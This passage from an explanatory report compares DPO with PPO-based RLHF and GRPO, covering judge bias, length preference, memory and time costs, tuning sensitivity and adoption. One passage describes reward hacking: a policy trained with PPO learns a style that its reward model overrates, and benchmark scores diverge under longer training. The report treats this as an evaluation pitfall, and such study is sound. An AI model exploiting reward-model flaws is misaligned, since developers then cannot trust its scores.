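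Rafailov and colleagues added the second prompt because GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used this prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's choices closer to human judgements overall. This was reasonable, but with the simple prompt GPT-4 would have chosen PPO's summaries more often than DPO's.

GPT-4's judgments matched people's on 67% of these pairs, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, they matched about 60% of the time. Evaluation by GPT-4 can still detect a large average difference between two methods, but a difference of a few points may reflect bias in its judgments.

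A preference for longer responses is the best-known of those tastes, and it can distort DPO as well as RLHF. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DPO can learn directly from the preference pairs, without a reward model, that longer responses usually win. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate to correct for this preference.

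A reward model used as a judge may also favour RLHF because it can share mistakes with the reward model used in PPO training, even if the two are separate, as they were in Xu and colleagues' experiments. If both overrate a certain style, the model trained with PPO will learn that style and score well for it.

Ivison and colleagues found signs of this kind of problem when they trained for longer. AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores on GSM8K and IFEval fell. Someone who saw only the AlpacaEval scores would have concluded that longer training was better.

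### Memory and computation

DPO uses two models during training, the policy and the reference policy. PPO uses these plus a reward model and a value function. If each model has 7 billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, the weights alone take 28 gigabytes for DPO and 56 for PPO. PPO also needs roughly twice the memory for gradients and optimiser state, because it updates both the policy and the value function, while DPO updates only the policy.

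Developers can reduce both figures. DPO trains on fixed responses, so developers can calculate the reference probabilities in advance and then remove the reference policy from memory. GRPO has no value function, which leaves three models. RLHF can also use a reward model smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT did.

PPO's larger drawback is its training time. Ivison and colleagues report that generating new responses took more than 95% of that time. They tried to speed this up by generating responses to more prompts at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently.

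| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The fastest version of PPO took a fifth as long as the slow version but scored only 0.1 points more than DPO's 61.0 on the same data. The policy changed several times while learning from each large batch of responses, so some responses were out of date by the time it learned from them. PPO therefore needed the slow version to get most of its advantage over DPO in this experiment.

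Published estimates of overall cost vary. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* advises developers to use PPO if they can afford four to eight times the training cost, but reports no measurements to support that range. In Li's experiments, GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the smallest model, GRPO cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and performed slightly worse. These ratios depend on response length and the speed of the generation software, so they would not apply directly to another project.

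### Tuning effort

PPO has more settings to choose than DPO, and a bad choice can ruin a run. Settings that work in one project may also fail in another. Ivison and colleagues sometimes saw training collapse when they went through the prompts more than once, and repeated updates on the same batch made training unstable. But Xu and colleagues got good results going through the prompts five times for dialogue and 16 times for programming.

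DPO has fewer settings than PPO. The main ones are $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. On HH-RLHF, DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 as Xu and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, while PPO's ranged from 0.629 to 0.720. But this range of $\beta$ is narrow. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for DPO and chose 0.01, a tenth of Xu and colleagues' value.

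DPO is more sensitive to its starting point. On APPS, Xu and colleagues started from either the pretrained Code Llama 13B or a version already fine-tuned on programming solutions. The average share of problems solved after training was:

| Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 12.8% | 15.1% |

Without fine-tuning on similar data, DPO was almost useless, while PPO performed only slightly worse. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. This adds a training stage, but it takes much less compute than generating responses throughout training.

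DPO shifts a developer's main work from keeping training stable, as in RLHF, to preparing data. A developer can reuse a good dataset across many DPO runs, and each run is fast enough to allow several attempts. One good RLHF run may produce a better model, but a developer with a limited budget may benefit more from the extra DPO attempts.

### What developers use

Ivison and colleagues list Mixtral-Instruct, along with Zephyr and Tülu 2, among the successful models trained with DPO by 2024. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls DPO the most widely adopted method for learning from preferences and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. The many public datasets of preference pairs also make it easy to use. Developers may choose DPO because they cannot afford the alternative, so its popularity is not evidence that it produces better models.

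Developers can also combine the methods. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* reports that they typically use DPO with clean, high-quality data to refine a model that has already had some alignment training. The survey describes DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels as the main obstacle to replacing PPO in large projects with noisy data.

RLHF is still used for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, includes an RLHF stage to make responses more helpful, harmless and concise, and the released model comes from this stage. The policy writes responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, and an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters scores them. The recipe doesn't use the dataset's human labels in this stage. Using an existing reward model lets the developer skip the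 first stage of RLHF, although someone else still had to collect preferences and train that model.

*Rufus-Air* also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset. The reward model had trouble scoring the responses reliably, so the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. As in Ivison and colleagues' experiment with extra prompts, covering more tasks did not help when the reward model could not score the responses well.

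To keep responses short, the recipe subtracts a penalty from an overlong response's score, but only if the score is positive. This works only if the reward model's zero point is suitable, and Bradley-Terry comparisons do not determine that point. Adding 10 to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but expose many more overlong responses to the penalty, which would change the trained policy. Anyone reusing the recipe with a different reward model would first need to check where its scores lie relative to zero.
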